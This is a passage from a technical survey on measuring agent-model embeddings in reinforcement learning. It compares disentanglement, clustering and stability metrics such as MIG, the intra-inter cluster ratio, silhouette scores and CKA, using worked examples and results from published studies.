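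Predicting actions resembles answering such questions. If goal and cost have different weights at two junctions, and a modeller assigns the right probability to a left turn at each, those two probabilities determine both factors. But ToMnet does not meet the theorem's conditions. It predicts behaviour for one situation at a time, whereas the learner in the theorem answers all questions at once from the same internal state. The theorem also guarantees a linear readout only from the state just before the output, and ToMnet's character embedding is many nonlinear layers earlier. The theorem gives some reason to expect that a modeller with accurate and varied predictions will represent the factors somewhere, but not that its character embedding will hold them in a readable form.

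### Whether the choice of axes matters

MIG gives A the maximum score and B zero, which may seem unfair because the linear reader in the first section could use B's embedding as easily as A's. Vafidis and colleagues found that individual units in their networks responded to both factors, although a linear probe could separate the factors. They suggest that scores based on single units may miss this kind of disentanglement. Similarly, Rabinowitz and colleagues could have missed structure in ToMnet's original embedding if it lay along directions other than the axes they plotted.

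If only a linear layer uses the embedding, the objection is correct, but it also counts against requiring orthogonal directions instead, because a linear layer can undo stretching as well as rotation. Shrinking B's second axis to a tenth of its original scale reduces the angle between the directions for reading the goal and the cost from 90 to 11 degrees, but the modeller can still make the same predictions.

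Other uses of the representation do depend on the axes. People usually look at plots of one or two coordinates. Decision trees split on single coordinates, swap tests exchange them, and ToMnet's bottleneck adds noise to each one separately. For these uses, B is worse than A. To check whether the axes are the only problem, an experimenter can fit the best rotation on some of the agents and compute MIG on the others. This would raise B's score from 0 to 1.

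The quadrant test of Vafidis and colleagues does not depend on the choice of axes and is easy to adapt to a crossed population. The experimenter trains a linear probe for the cost on every combination of factors except one, then tests it on the missing combination. With the four agents, the probe learns from three and predicts the cost of the fourth, (−1, −1). It succeeds with embeddings A, B and C. With (g, gc), the only linear rule that fits the three training agents predicts +3 for the fourth, whose true cost is −1. Rotating this embedding cannot help, because how to read the cost from it depends on the goal.

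The same test can also expose problems described in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. The paper calls a representation *fractured* if it stores one concept in several disconnected pieces, and *entangled* if changing one concept disturbs others. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Users of the website Picbreeder bred the first by repeatedly choosing images they liked. The second has the same architecture but learned by gradient descent to copy the finished picture.

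The skull is nearly symmetrical, and in the bred network this symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Changing certain single weights in that network opens the mouth or closes one eye. In the trained copy, the two halves of the picture become symmetrical only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns, and changing any single weight distorts the skull. The paper tests whether a rotation would reveal order in the copy by examining the copy's activity along its main directions of variation instead of its individual neurons. It also changes the weights in random directions, which do not depend on the choice of axes. The copy remained disordered, whereas the bred skull still changed in meaningful ways.

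This position paper studies networks that each draw one picture, and its main evidence is visual. Still, it shows that rotation can't fix every representation that looks disordered.

A modeller could be fractured in a similar way. Suppose it stores the cost in its second coordinate for agents with one goal and in its third for agents with the other, leaving the unused coordinate at zero. A linear probe trained on all four agents recovers the cost perfectly by adding the two coordinates, so ordinary probing doesn't reveal the fracture. But if the probe is trained on only three agents, leaving out the one with a low cost in the third coordinate, the rule with the smallest weights that fits those three predicts +0.6 for the fourth, whose cost is −1.

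## Clustering: whether like agents are placed together

Two episodes of the same agent should give similar embeddings. It may also be useful for agents of the same kind, such as those with the same goal, to have similar embeddings. A modeller can meet either requirement without the other. Grouping each agent's episodes tightly is good enough for recognising a returning opponent, even if the groups are placed without regard to what the agents have in common. If the modeller instead separates agents by goal but mixes up individuals who share one, its embeddings are still good enough for choosing among a few prepared responses. The usual scores for both requirements compare distances between embeddings, so unlike the mutual information gap (MIG), they don't change when the embedding space is rotated.

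### The intra-inter cluster ratio

Grover and colleagues defined a score for the first requirement, the *intra-inter cluster ratio*. Suppose agent i has m test episodes, with embeddings t₁ to t_m. The average distance within the agent is

Wᵢ = (1/m²) Σₐ Σ_b ‖tₐ − t_b‖,

where a and b both run over all m episodes. Bᵢⱼ is the average distance between an embedding of agent i and an embedding of another agent j. The ratio is the mean of Wᵢ over all agents divided by the mean of Bᵢⱼ over all pairs of agents, and lower is better.

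In modeller A from the four-agent example, each agent has two embeddings 0.2 apart. The double sum has four terms, two of 0.2 and two of zero, because it includes the distance from each embedding to itself. W is therefore 0.1. Embeddings of different agents are 2.28 apart on average, so the ratio is 0.044. B has the same ratio because rotation preserves distances. In C, the shrunken second axis reduces the average distance between agents to 1.42, and the ratio rises to 0.071.

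C's ratio of 0.071 is still very low, although C hardly separates agents that differ only in cost. If someone mislabels C's episodes by pairing each low-cost episode with the matching high-cost episode of the same goal, the paired embeddings are again 0.2 apart, so the ratio is still exactly 0.071. The same mistake in A raises the ratio from 0.044 to 0.51. C's ratio stays low despite the problem because it averages over all three other agents, two of which are far away.

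### The silhouette score

The *silhouette score* compares each embedding with the nearest other group instead of the average one. For an embedding i, let aᵢ be its mean distance to the other members of its own group, and bᵢ its mean distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its score is

sᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ) / max(aᵢ, bᵢ),

which runs from −1 to 1, and the overall score is the average. Researchers often apply it to groups that an algorithm has found, but it works equally well with known ones. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025), for instance, applies it to synthetic faces grouped by the image generator that made them. For modellers, the groups can be individual agents or all agents that share a factor.

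| Modeller | Intra-inter ratio | Silhouette by agent | Silhouette by goal | Silhouette by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.044 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.071 | 0.17 | 0.89 | −0.20 |

The silhouette by agent shows C's weakness, but C scores far better than A by goal because it barely represents cost. In a crossed population, agents with the same goal differ in cost, so an embedding that represents cost clearly has to spread them out. A moderate score on every factor can therefore be better than a high score on one.

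### Three ways of training one encoder

Grover and colleagues used their ratio to compare three training methods. The encoder is a small network that turns each observation and action into a vector, and the embedding is the average of these vectors over an episode. (Wang and colleagues later reimplemented it for their poker agents.)

- *Imitation* uses two episodes of one agent. A second network receives the embedding of one episode and learns to predict the agent's actions in the other.
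- *Identification* uses two episodes of one agent, with embeddings r and p, and one episode of a different agent, with embedding n. The loss is (1 + exp(‖r − n‖ − ‖r − p‖))⁻². It is close to 0 if n is much further from r than p is, ¼ if they are equally far, and close to 1 if p is much further.
- *Hybrid* training adds the two losses, with a weight of between 0.01 and 0.5 on identification.

The first population was 25 agents that controlled four-legged robots in RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling game. Some had learned by playing against themselves and others in pairs. Each pair of agents met in ten matches of up to 500 steps. Besides the ratio, Grover and colleagues measured how accurately a classifier could predict a win, loss or draw from the two agents' embeddings. "Known" and "new" in the table correspond to weak and strong generalisation.

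| Training | Ratio, known agents | Ratio, new agents | Outcome accuracy, known agents | Outcome accuracy, new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Identification | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Hybrid | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Identification trains the distances directly, yet it gave the worst ratios. One possible reason is that its loss depends on the difference between two distances, whereas the ratio depends on their quotient. If p is 10 units from r and n is 15 units from r, the loss is only about 0.00004, so training can barely reduce it further, but the quotient is still 0.67.

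The second population came from ParticleWorld, a cooperative task with 28 speakers and 28 listeners. A speaker sees the colour of a target landmark and sends a binary message to a listener, which must move to it. To make the speakers differ, Grover and colleagues blocked one or two of the seven bits in each speaker's channel, which gives 7 + 21 = 28 combinations. Each listener trained with only two speakers and adapted to how they signalled. The modeller embedded the listeners, and a new speaker then learned to communicate with several listeners, given their embeddings. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

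| Training | Ratio, known listeners | Ratio, new listeners | New speaker's reward with test listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| No embedding | – | – | −18.99 |
| Imitation | 0.58 | 0.86 | −17.75 |
| Identification | 0.50 | 0.82 | −17.68 |
| Hybrid | 0.54 | 0.85 | −17.20 |

The embedding with the lowest ratio was not always the most useful. On new RoboSumo agents, hybrid embeddings had the lowest ratio but predicted outcomes less accurately than imitation embeddings. In ParticleWorld, identification embeddings had the lowest ratio, but the speaker earned the highest reward with hybrid embeddings. Both gaps are small. The five new wrestlers played only 100 matches among themselves, so an accuracy of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points, which is more than the difference between imitation and hybrid. The ParticleWorld rewards come from only four test listeners.

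In another experiment, the ratio did match usefulness. Grover and colleagues trained new wrestlers that received an embedding of their opponent, then had them fight each other. The wrestler with hybrid embeddings won 67 per cent of its matches against one without embeddings, 61 per cent against the imitation version and 57 per cent against the identification version. Giving the wrestlers another opponent's embedding, or a vector of zeros, made them play worse, so they were using the embeddings. Three training methods are too few to establish how closely the ratio tracks usefulness, but these experiments are enough to show that it can't replace a test of the intended use.

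The ParticleWorld ratios may also partly reflect the speakers, because a listener's observations include the messages it receives and different speakers have different blocked bits. Grover and colleagues held out one speaker for each known listener. If all of a listener's test episodes involve that speaker, an embedding that captured only the speaker's habits could still achieve a low ratio. New listeners come with two speakers each, which would spread out such embeddings and could help explain why the ratios rise above 0.8. The simpler explanation, that the encoder handles unfamiliar listeners badly, also fits the ratios.

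### The ratio when agents are indistinguishable

Grover and colleagues take any ratio below 1 as a sign that the embeddings identify the agent. But the formula counts each embedding's zero distance to itself, which lowers the ratio even when there is nothing to find. Suppose the embeddings contain no information about the agent, so that any two of them are on average d apart. Of the m² terms in the sum for one agent, m are zero. The average distance within an agent is therefore d(m − 1)/m, the average distance between agents is d, and the expected ratio is about

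(m − 1)/m.

This null value, the ratio expected from a modeller that has learned nothing about the agents, is 0.5 with two episodes per agent, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten.

The flaw hardly affects Grover and colleagues' conclusions, because they had many test episodes. Each new wrestler met four others ten times each, or 40 episodes, so the null value is 39/40, or 0.975, and the ratios were below 0.3. ParticleWorld had 1,000 episodes for each pairing, so its null value is almost exactly 1. But a ratio from a test with ten episodes per agent isn't comparable with one from a test with 1,000. Dividing by m(m − 1) instead of m² leaves out the zero distances and returns the null value to 1.

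Another solution is to estimate the null value by shuffling. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) does this for silhouette scores. It represents 66 values from an AI constitution, a document about how a language model should behave, in five different ways, and groups them by similarity. Raw silhouettes aren't comparable across the five representations, because they also depend on how spread out the distances are. The paper therefore draws 2,000 random partitions with the same group sizes and reports

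S* = (S − μ)/σ,

where S is the actual silhouette, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the random ones. To adapt this to a modeller, an experimenter would shuffle the agents' names among the episodes. The adjusted score tends to grow with the number of episodes, because the random scores then vary less, so it suits comparisons between modellers on one population better than comparisons between populations.

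Modeller C's low ratio of 0.071 comes almost entirely from the agents' goals, but a full shuffle wouldn't show this. It gives an average ratio of about 0.5, far above C's, because it also mixes agents with different goals. Shuffling only among agents with the same goal gives C an average of 0.081, barely above its actual ratio. The same shuffle gives A an average of 0.35, far above its actual 0.044.

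### CLAM and the effect of dimension

*Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used the ratio for CLAM, an encoder that receives only the learning agent's observations. During training, CLAM takes two excerpts from each episode, hides some steps of one, and learns to give the two excerpts similar embeddings while keeping them away from those of other episodes. Ma and colleagues tested it in a game where the learning agent is prey chased by three predators, which follow one of ten fixed combinations of policies. The table gives ratios after different numbers of steps.

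| Version | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 30 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAM | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Without hidden steps | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| With simple averaging over time | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Ma and colleagues also treat any value below 1 as a sign of a good representation. With ten episodes per policy, 0.89 would be about the null value. Yet a classifier trained on CLAM's embeddings identified the policy about 60 per cent of the time within the first ten steps, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Without hidden steps, its accuracy was below 40 per cent, although the ratio at step 10 was the same as with them.

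The ratio can miss such information because it weights all dimensions of the embedding equally. Suppose an embedding has 100 coordinates, each with random noise of standard deviation 1, and two agents differ by 6 in just one of them. Two embeddings of the same agent are about √200 = 14.1 apart, and two embeddings of different agents are about √236 = 15.4 apart, so the ratio is 0.92 even with many episodes. But a threshold halfway between the agents on the coordinate where they differ identifies them correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. A high ratio therefore means that most of the variation between embeddings comes from something other than differences between agents, and the embedding may still contain information about the agent.

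CLAM's training may add to that variation. It treats any two episodes as different, even if the predators followed the same policy in both. With ten equally common policies, about a tenth of the pairs of excerpts that CLAM learns to keep apart come from the same policy.

### Comparing found groups with true groups

For the second requirement, an experimenter can let an algorithm group the embeddings and compare the result with the true kinds of agent. The *variation of information* between the true groups C and the found groups C′ is

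VI(C, C′) = H(C) + H(C′) − 2I(C; C′),

where H is entropy and I is mutual information. It is zero if the groupings are identical and grows as either one contains information that the other lacks. In modeller C, the obvious division into two groups follows the goal. Its variation of information is 0 from the true goal groups and 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits from the true cost groups.

*Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games* (Corona, Alaniz and Akata, 2019) applies this test to a modeller that learns what its partners understand. A speaker and a listener see two images, and the speaker names one attribute, such as "black wing", to indicate which image it means. Listeners understand some attributes well and others badly. An effectively colour-blind listener, for example, often chooses wrongly when the speaker names a colour. After each game, the speaker's recurrent network updates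 an embedding of the listener, using only the attribute named and whether the listener chose correctly.

The population had 25 kinds of listener with 100 individuals each, and each kind had its own probabilities of understanding each attribute. Corona and colleagues played about 50,000 sequences of games with new listeners of the same kinds and grouped the resulting embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups. They set this number to 25, the true number of kinds. These groups matched the true ones more closely than a random assignment did, whichever strategy the speaker used to choose attributes. Speakers that chose attributes at random during practice took much longer to reach good groupings than those that chose more deliberately.

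But random assignment is a weak baseline. With 25 equally common kinds, the true and random groupings each have an entropy of 4.6 bits, so the variation of information between them is about 9.3 bits. Putting every listener in one group gives only 4.6 bits, because that grouping has no entropy, even though it doesn't distinguish between listeners at all. An uninformative embedding could therefore beat the baseline if k-means produced a few large groups and many small ones. Shuffling the k-means labels among the sequences would be a fairer control, because it preserves the group sizes.

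More recent work often uses *normalised mutual information*, which rescales I(C; C′) to run from 0 to 1. In *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two new methods for grouping episodes by policy scored 0.99 on data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. But grouping the episodes by total reward alone scored 0.97. The policies evidently differed so much in skill that a method could score well without representing how they behaved. A simple baseline like total reward is as important for clustering as an untrained encoder is for probing.

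If the kinds of agent are not known, an experimenter also has to choose the number of groups. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) grouped embeddings of partners' strategies and chose the number of groups by silhouette score. It then tested whether that number was useful by using the groups to train an agent to cooperate with new partners. Both the silhouette score and the team's score were highest with 11 groups.

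| Number of groups | Team score (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 651 ± 28 |
| 2 | 702 ± 12 |
| 4 | 620 ± 39 |
| 8 | 741 ± 79 |
| 11 | 866 ± 15 |
| 14 | 725 ± 41 |
| 16 | 649 ± 26 |

This is good evidence that the silhouette can pick a useful grouping, but it comes from a single layout of the game, and the paper notes that no theory guarantees the match.

Sometimes the relevant kind belongs to a team rather than an individual. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained a modeller that produces one embedding for a whole team and another for each member. In a game that rewards two agents for going to compatible regions, each agent learned to go to either region A or region B. The team embeddings formed three groups rather than four, because going to B together earned nothing. Grouping the agents separately would not have shown which combinations occurred.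 The same modeller also received 400 shuffled episodes from four stages of training in hide-and-seek. Its embeddings formed groups that closely matched human descriptions of the stages, such as "fort building" and "ramp use", though the evidence for the match is a plot.

### Good clusters with poor predictions, and the reverse

Omidshafiei and colleagues also compared their modeller with two simpler ones. They grouped the embeddings and measured how far the *episodes* in each group lay from the group's average episode. Shrinking or stretching the embedding can't improve this score, because it measures distances between behaviours. In a task with three agents climbing hills, their modeller and a plain variational autoencoder had similar distances, 0.17 and 0.18, but the modeller's error in predicting actions was 1.3 and the autoencoder's was 6.9. A recurrent network that predicted the next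 action had a lower error than the autoencoder, at 4.8, but produced much looser groups, with a distance of 0.47.

*Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (Kang and Narasimhan, 2026) found a similar divergence. Its modeller receives episodes without the agents' names. One shared network predicts actions from states, and a vector for each episode adjusts how the network makes those predictions. To embed a new episode, the modeller freezes the network and changes only the vector until the predictions fit the episode. The paper compared this method with encoders that compute an embedding directly from past behaviour.

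An encoder can evidently predict actions well from recent events without separating the policies behind them. On the largest dataset from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the encoder with the lowest median squared error in predicting actions had an error of 0.313, but a linear probe on its embeddings identified the policy only 76 per cent of the time. The fitted vectors had a higher error, 0.398, but a probe on them identified the policy every time. These results come from only two random seeds, and the fitted method's error varied considerably between them.

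Embeddings can also form clusters without capturing how agents choose their actions. In the public versions of these robot datasets, beginner, intermediate and expert policies tend to visit different states, so an embedding can separate them by those states alone. Kang and Narasimhan therefore tested the same policies on different ranges of states or actions. On Formula One data, their method was the best at recognising drivers on circuits held out of training, but it was right only 19 per cent of the time. It did worse than several simpler encoders at recognising chess players, whose repeated openings and habits provide easier clues.

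An untrained encoder can also pass on such clues, so it is as useful a control for clustering scores as for probes. It passes on little in Kuhn poker, where Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues did hardly better than chance when they tried to identify opponents from its embeddings.

### When agents should not form separate clusters

If two agents have different names but the same policy, their embeddings should overlap, but a test based on names counts this as a failure. If every policy in a population appears under two names, even the best embedding gives a silhouette by agent near zero, because the nearest other group is always the duplicate. A classifier can identify the agent at most half the time. The intra-inter ratio hardly changes, because it averages over all the other agents. With ten such pairs, it rises by about 5 per cent. Its insensitivity to close neighbours, which was a weakness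 in modeller C, is an advantage here.

Some agents are near-duplicates. Two of CLAM's ten predator policies overlapped in a plot of the embeddings, and Ma and colleagues found that they behaved alike. In one environment of *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the policies differed only near the start, so one network could imitate them all with little error without distinguishing them. The experimenter can check whether overlapping embeddings are a mistake by comparing the agents' action probabilities in the same situations. If the probabilities are equal, the agents should count as one when scoring.

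An agent that adapts to its opponents causes the opposite problem. A poker player might bluff often against cautious players and rarely against bold ones. A single match shows only half of this pattern, so embeddings from matches against the two types of opponent will probably be far apart, and that distance will count as an error in the ratio. An embedding that stored the whole pattern could stay in one place, but only if the modeller had observed both types of match.

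Training can also encourage a modeller to ignore the opponent. Wang and colleagues train their contrastive encoder to produce similar embeddings for two episodes of the same agent against different opponents. This makes sense for their agents, whose policies are fixed, but for an adaptive agent it might remove the adaptation from the embedding. The choice of opponent seems to have mattered even in RoboSumo, where embeddings computed from the wrestlers' matches with each other were more useful to a new wrestler than embeddings from their matches with the new wrestler. Grover and colleagues suggest that the wrestlers may have interacted differently with the new one. Reporting separate distances for an agent's episodes against the same opponent and against different opponents would show how much of the spread comes from the opponent.

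Some traits vary continuously, so they have no natural groups. Suppose agents differ only in caution, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a one-dimensional embedding stores this value exactly. Cutting the range in half gives a silhouette score of 0.63, and cutting it into ten equal parts gives 0.54. Both scores are fairly high, although there are no clusters. *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026) describes the same bias toward coarser divisions in an analysis of walking robots, whose movements also change continuously. Coarser divisions tend to score higher whether or not they correspond to real phases of movement.

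Wang and colleagues divided one such trait, how often a poker agent bets or raises, into five classes and trained a classifier to predict them. Using classes makes the results easy to report, but it separates nearly identical agents that fall on either side of a boundary and ignores differences within a class. It would be better to predict the trait's value with a probe, or to test whether the distance between two agents' embeddings grows with the difference in the trait.

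### Why a t-SNE picture is weak evidence

Papers on agent models often show clusters with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points in a plane. It converts the distances between the original points into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then moves points in the plane until the distances there give similar probabilities. It prioritises keeping near neighbours together. The sizes of clusters in the picture and the gaps between them need not correspond to anything in the original embedding.

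Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, tested how stable t-SNE plots are. They repeatedly plotted a trained agent's internal representations of about 25,000 game states. Halving the number of states changed the layout drastically, and so did changing the random seed, because t-SNE starts from random positions and can settle on different solutions. The method also split single groups of similar states into many small islands. Zhang and colleagues were promoting their own alternative, and they plotted game states rather than agents, but the same problems can affect plots of agents.

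Ma and colleagues' t-SNE plot of CLAM's embeddings from step 25 makes the predator policies look much more separate than they are. In the plot, the policies form distinct clusters with a single overlap. But the ratios at steps 20 and 30 are 0.78 and 0.75, so two embeddings of the same policy are on average about three quarters as far apart as two embeddings of different policies. Distinct clusters are compatible with these ratios, because most of an embedding's nearest neighbours may share its policy even when the policies are not far apart.

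Grover and colleagues instead plotted the three directions in which the embeddings varied most. Such a projection is linear, so it can't split a continuous spread into separate clusters, but it can hide a separation in other directions. They showed ten episodes from each of five randomly chosen agents, which is too few to judge a population of 25. An experimenter can check any such plot by counting how often an embedding's nearest neighbour in the full space comes from the same agent. Kang and Narasimhan reported a score of this kind alongside their probes, and for the Formula One drivers it was only 12 per cent.

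## Stability: whether the embedding stays the same when it should

An agent's embedding can change for reasons unrelated to the agent. It may move from one step of an episode to the next, or differ between episodes because the board or the opponent is different. A modeller trained again from another seed may also embed the same agents differently. Papers call the absence of any of these changes "stability", but each kind of change needs its own measure. For example, two training runs may both produce embeddings that settle quickly in every episode, but in different places. A t-SNE plot can also change with the random seed even when the embeddings it shows stay the same.

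"Stability" can also refer to training. Papoudakis and colleagues credit their modeller, LIAM, with high stability during learning, meaning that it tolerated a larger learning rate than the policy trained alongside it. This is not evidence about where its embeddings lie.

### Over time within an episode

A good embedding changes while evidence about the agent arrives, then settles once further evidence adds little. Stability alone is not enough, because a modeller that gives the same vector at every step is perfectly stable but useless. Suppose an agent is equally likely to prefer the blue or the pink object, and a step towards blue is twice as likely if it prefers blue as if it prefers pink. After one step towards blue, the probability that it prefers blue is 67 per cent. Four more raise it to 80, 89, 94 and 97 per cent. An embedding that stores this probability changes by 0.17, 0.13, 0.09,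 0.05 and 0.03 over the five steps.

*Drift* is the distance between an agent's embeddings at consecutive steps, averaged over agents. Dividing it by the average distance between different agents' final embeddings makes it comparable across modellers whose embeddings have different scales. But drift alone favours a modeller that stops updating too early. If a modeller stopped updating after the first step in the example, its drift would be zero from then on, but it would still assign the agent's preference a probability of only 67 per cent.

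An experimenter should report drift together with decoding accuracy at each step. High drift with rising accuracy means that the modeller is learning about the agent, and low drift with high accuracy means that its embedding has settled. If drift is low and accuracy is poor, the modeller has stopped updating too soon or the episode contains no more evidence. If drift stays high while accuracy is flat, the embedding is changing with something other than the factor being decoded. Training a new probe at each step shows when the embedding contains the information. Applying a probe trained on late embeddings to earlier steps shows whether the modeller stores it in the same place throughout.

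LIAM is an early example of measuring accuracy over time. In one of its test environments, two agents are each assigned red, green or blue and must go to the landmark of their own colour. Each agent sees only the other's colour and has to work out its own from the other's messages and reactions. LIAM receives what one agent observes and does, and its decoder reconstructs what the other agent observes, including the first agent's colour. After ten steps, LIAM identified this colour more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. It predicted the other agent's actions with similar accuracy.

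In one episode, LIAM's reconstructed values for the three colours all started near 0.3, so it had no information about the colour. By step 7 the value for blue was the highest, and the agent headed for the blue landmark. The correct colour was red, and the reconstruction switched to red after step 10. The embedding had to change to correct the mistake, so training a modeller to minimise drift could make such mistakes last longer.

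Papoudakis and colleagues report accuracy but not drift. The drift of LIAM's whole embedding would be hard to interpret, because the embedding also has to encode the other agent's changing surroundings and would keep changing after the colour had been determined. Measuring how much a probe's prediction of the colour changes at each step would be more informative.

Drift also depends on how the modeller stores its belief. If the embedding in the blue-and-pink example held the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability, it would move by the same amount with every step towards blue, even after the probability had almost stopped changing. ToMnet's character embedding has a similar property because it is a sum over past episodes. The embedding from ten episodes may be twice as long as the one from five, although both describe the same agent. To avoid this, the experimenter can compare embeddings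 based on equal numbers of episodes, or measure how much the modeller's predictions change on a fixed set of situations.

### Across circumstances

An agent's lasting properties don't change when it meets a new opponent or plays on a new board, so the part of the embedding that describes them shouldn't change either. The simplest measure divides the average distance between one agent's episodes in different circumstances by the average distance between its episodes in the same circumstances. A ratio of 1 means the circumstances make no difference. In modeller A from the four-agent example, two episodes of one agent lie 0.2 apart. If a second kind of board shifts every embedding by 0.5 along the first axis, episodes from different boards are 0.5 apart on average, and the ratio is 2.5.

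Whether such a shift does harm depends on how the embedding is used. A probe trained on the first board to predict the goal from the sign of the first coordinate still works after a shift of 0.5, because agents with goal −1 move only to about −0.5. After a shift of 1.5, it misclassifies all of those agents. Training the probe in one circumstance and testing it in another therefore gives information that the ratio doesn't. Since the shift is the same for every agent, the experimenter could correct it by subtracting each board's average embedding. This would not work if the board moved different agents in different directions.

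Papoudakis and colleagues plotted LIAM's embeddings at step 20 for ten policies of the other agent, and the embeddings of each policy fell into more than one cluster. They suspect that the clusters reflect the first agent's colour and the messages it received. If so, the embeddings are unstable across circumstances, but this is necessary because the agent needs information about its colour. ToMnet avoids this conflict between stability and usefulness by storing lasting properties and the current situation in separate embeddings. Zhu and colleagues found instability that served no purpose: irrelevant changes of wording shifted language models' representations of a character's belief.

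### Across training runs

To compare two training runs, the experimenter gives both modellers the same episodes and puts their embeddings in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each agent and a column for each coordinate. After subtracting each column's average, the experimenter can compare the tables using one of several measures, which differ mainly in the changes they ignore.

- *Matched correlation* pairs each coordinate of X with one coordinate of Y so that the total absolute correlation is as high as possible, then averages the correlations. It ignores the order of the coordinates, their signs and their individual scales, but not rotation.
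- *Procrustes alignment* finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings XQ as close as possible to Y. The score is the correlation between the aligned tables. It ignores rotation, reflection and overall scale, but not the stretching of one axis relative to another. If the embeddings have different lengths, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, add zeros to the shorter one.
- *Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the inner products between agents in X with those in Y. It ignores the same changes as Procrustes alignment and works directly on embeddings of different lengths. Its formula is

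CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

The mean canonical correlation stays the same under any invertible linear change to the embedding. A missing coordinate counts as a correlation of zero in this mean. The table gives all four scores for the running example and for a modeller that stores only the goal.

| Pair | Matched correlation | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Mean canonical correlation |
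|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (rotated) | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C (cost shrunk) | 1 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1 |
| A and goal only | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

Each of B's coordinates mixes goal and cost equally, so it has a correlation of only 0.71 with either of A's coordinates. CKA is unaffected by the rotation and equals 1 for A and B. For A and C, XᵀY has 4 and 0.4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 16.16. The denominator is 5.66 × 4.00, so CKA is 0.71 even though A and C hold the same information.

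CKA hardly distinguishes a modeller that shrinks the cost from one that discards it, with scores of 0.714 and 0.707. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and the cost contributes almost nothing to the variation in C. A low CKA between two runs could therefore mean that one run lost a factor or that it stored the factor on a smaller scale. Canonical correlation and probes can both distinguish these cases.

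### Which differences the training objective permits

If the training objective doesn't favour any particular axes for the embedding, we shouldn't expect two runs to produce the same ones. *Identifiability* theory studies how much two models can differ while making exactly the same predictions. Its results indicate which differences between runs a stability measure should ignore.

Nielsen and colleagues study models in which the probability of a label y given an input x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the embedding and g(y) is a vector for the label. The argument that a model's predictions determine its embedding up to a linear map has three steps.

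1. Choose a reference label y₀. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y and y₀ is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. If a second model with embedding f′ and label vectors g′ gives the same probabilities, this product is the same in both models for every label and input.
3. If the embedding has M dimensions and M of the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, the products determine f(x) completely. They give f(x) = T f′(x), with the same matrix T for every input.

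The theorem also requires the embeddings to vary in all M dimensions, which makes T invertible. Together, the two requirements form the *diversity condition*. Language models can meet it easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 possible next tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions in its representation. A modeller that only predicts which of five moves an agent will make can't meet it if the embedding has more than four dimensions. If an eight-dimensional embedding fed directly into such an output layer, at least four of its directions would have no effect on the predictions, so training on prediction error alone would not determine the embedding along those directions. Predicting more about the agent, as ToMnet does, adds constraints.

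As the first section explained, this guarantee fails when predictions are merely close in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Nielsen and colleagues found a stricter distance under which models that are close have similar embeddings. For each label, it rescales the log probabilities of both models, subtracts one from the other, and takes the standard deviation of the difference across inputs. It does the same across labels for each input, then keeps the largest value. Two further terms had negligible weight in the experiments. Because the distance uses log probabilities, differences between the models on very unlikely labels count as much as differences on likely ones.

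The theorem states that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the embeddings is at most 2Mε. Dissimilarity ranges from 0 to 1 and is computed after multiplying each embedding by its model's label vectors. The theorem assumes that both models satisfy a slightly stronger form of the diversity condition, that no label's probability stays in a constant ratio to the reference label's, and that the covariance matrices are invertible.

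The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), or 0.25 for a two-dimensional embedding. The two CIFAR-10 runs from the first section were about 1.55 apart, so the theorem does not limit how much their embeddings could differ. The distance did detect the problem in the constructed models, where it stayed near 1.32 as the Kullback–Leibler divergence fell almost to zero. Nielsen and colleagues expect that a tighter bound exists.

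If the objective permits any invertible linear change, the difference between A and C matters no more than the difference between A and B. That favours canonical correlation over CKA. But the researchers who introduced CKA to machine learning objected that ignoring all linear changes makes trained and untrained networks look alike, as Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) recount in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*. Sample size also limits this approach. With 120 agents, a linear map from an embedding with 119 independent coordinates can reproduce any other embedding exactly, even if the two are unrelated.

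The choice of stability measure should depend on how the embedding will be used. If someone will retrain a linear layer on the new embedding, canonical correlation on a large population is appropriate. If a program compares distances between agents, those distances should survive retraining, so CKA or Procrustes alignment is better. If someone reads single coordinates, only matched correlation tests the stability they need.

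### Tests of the similarity measures

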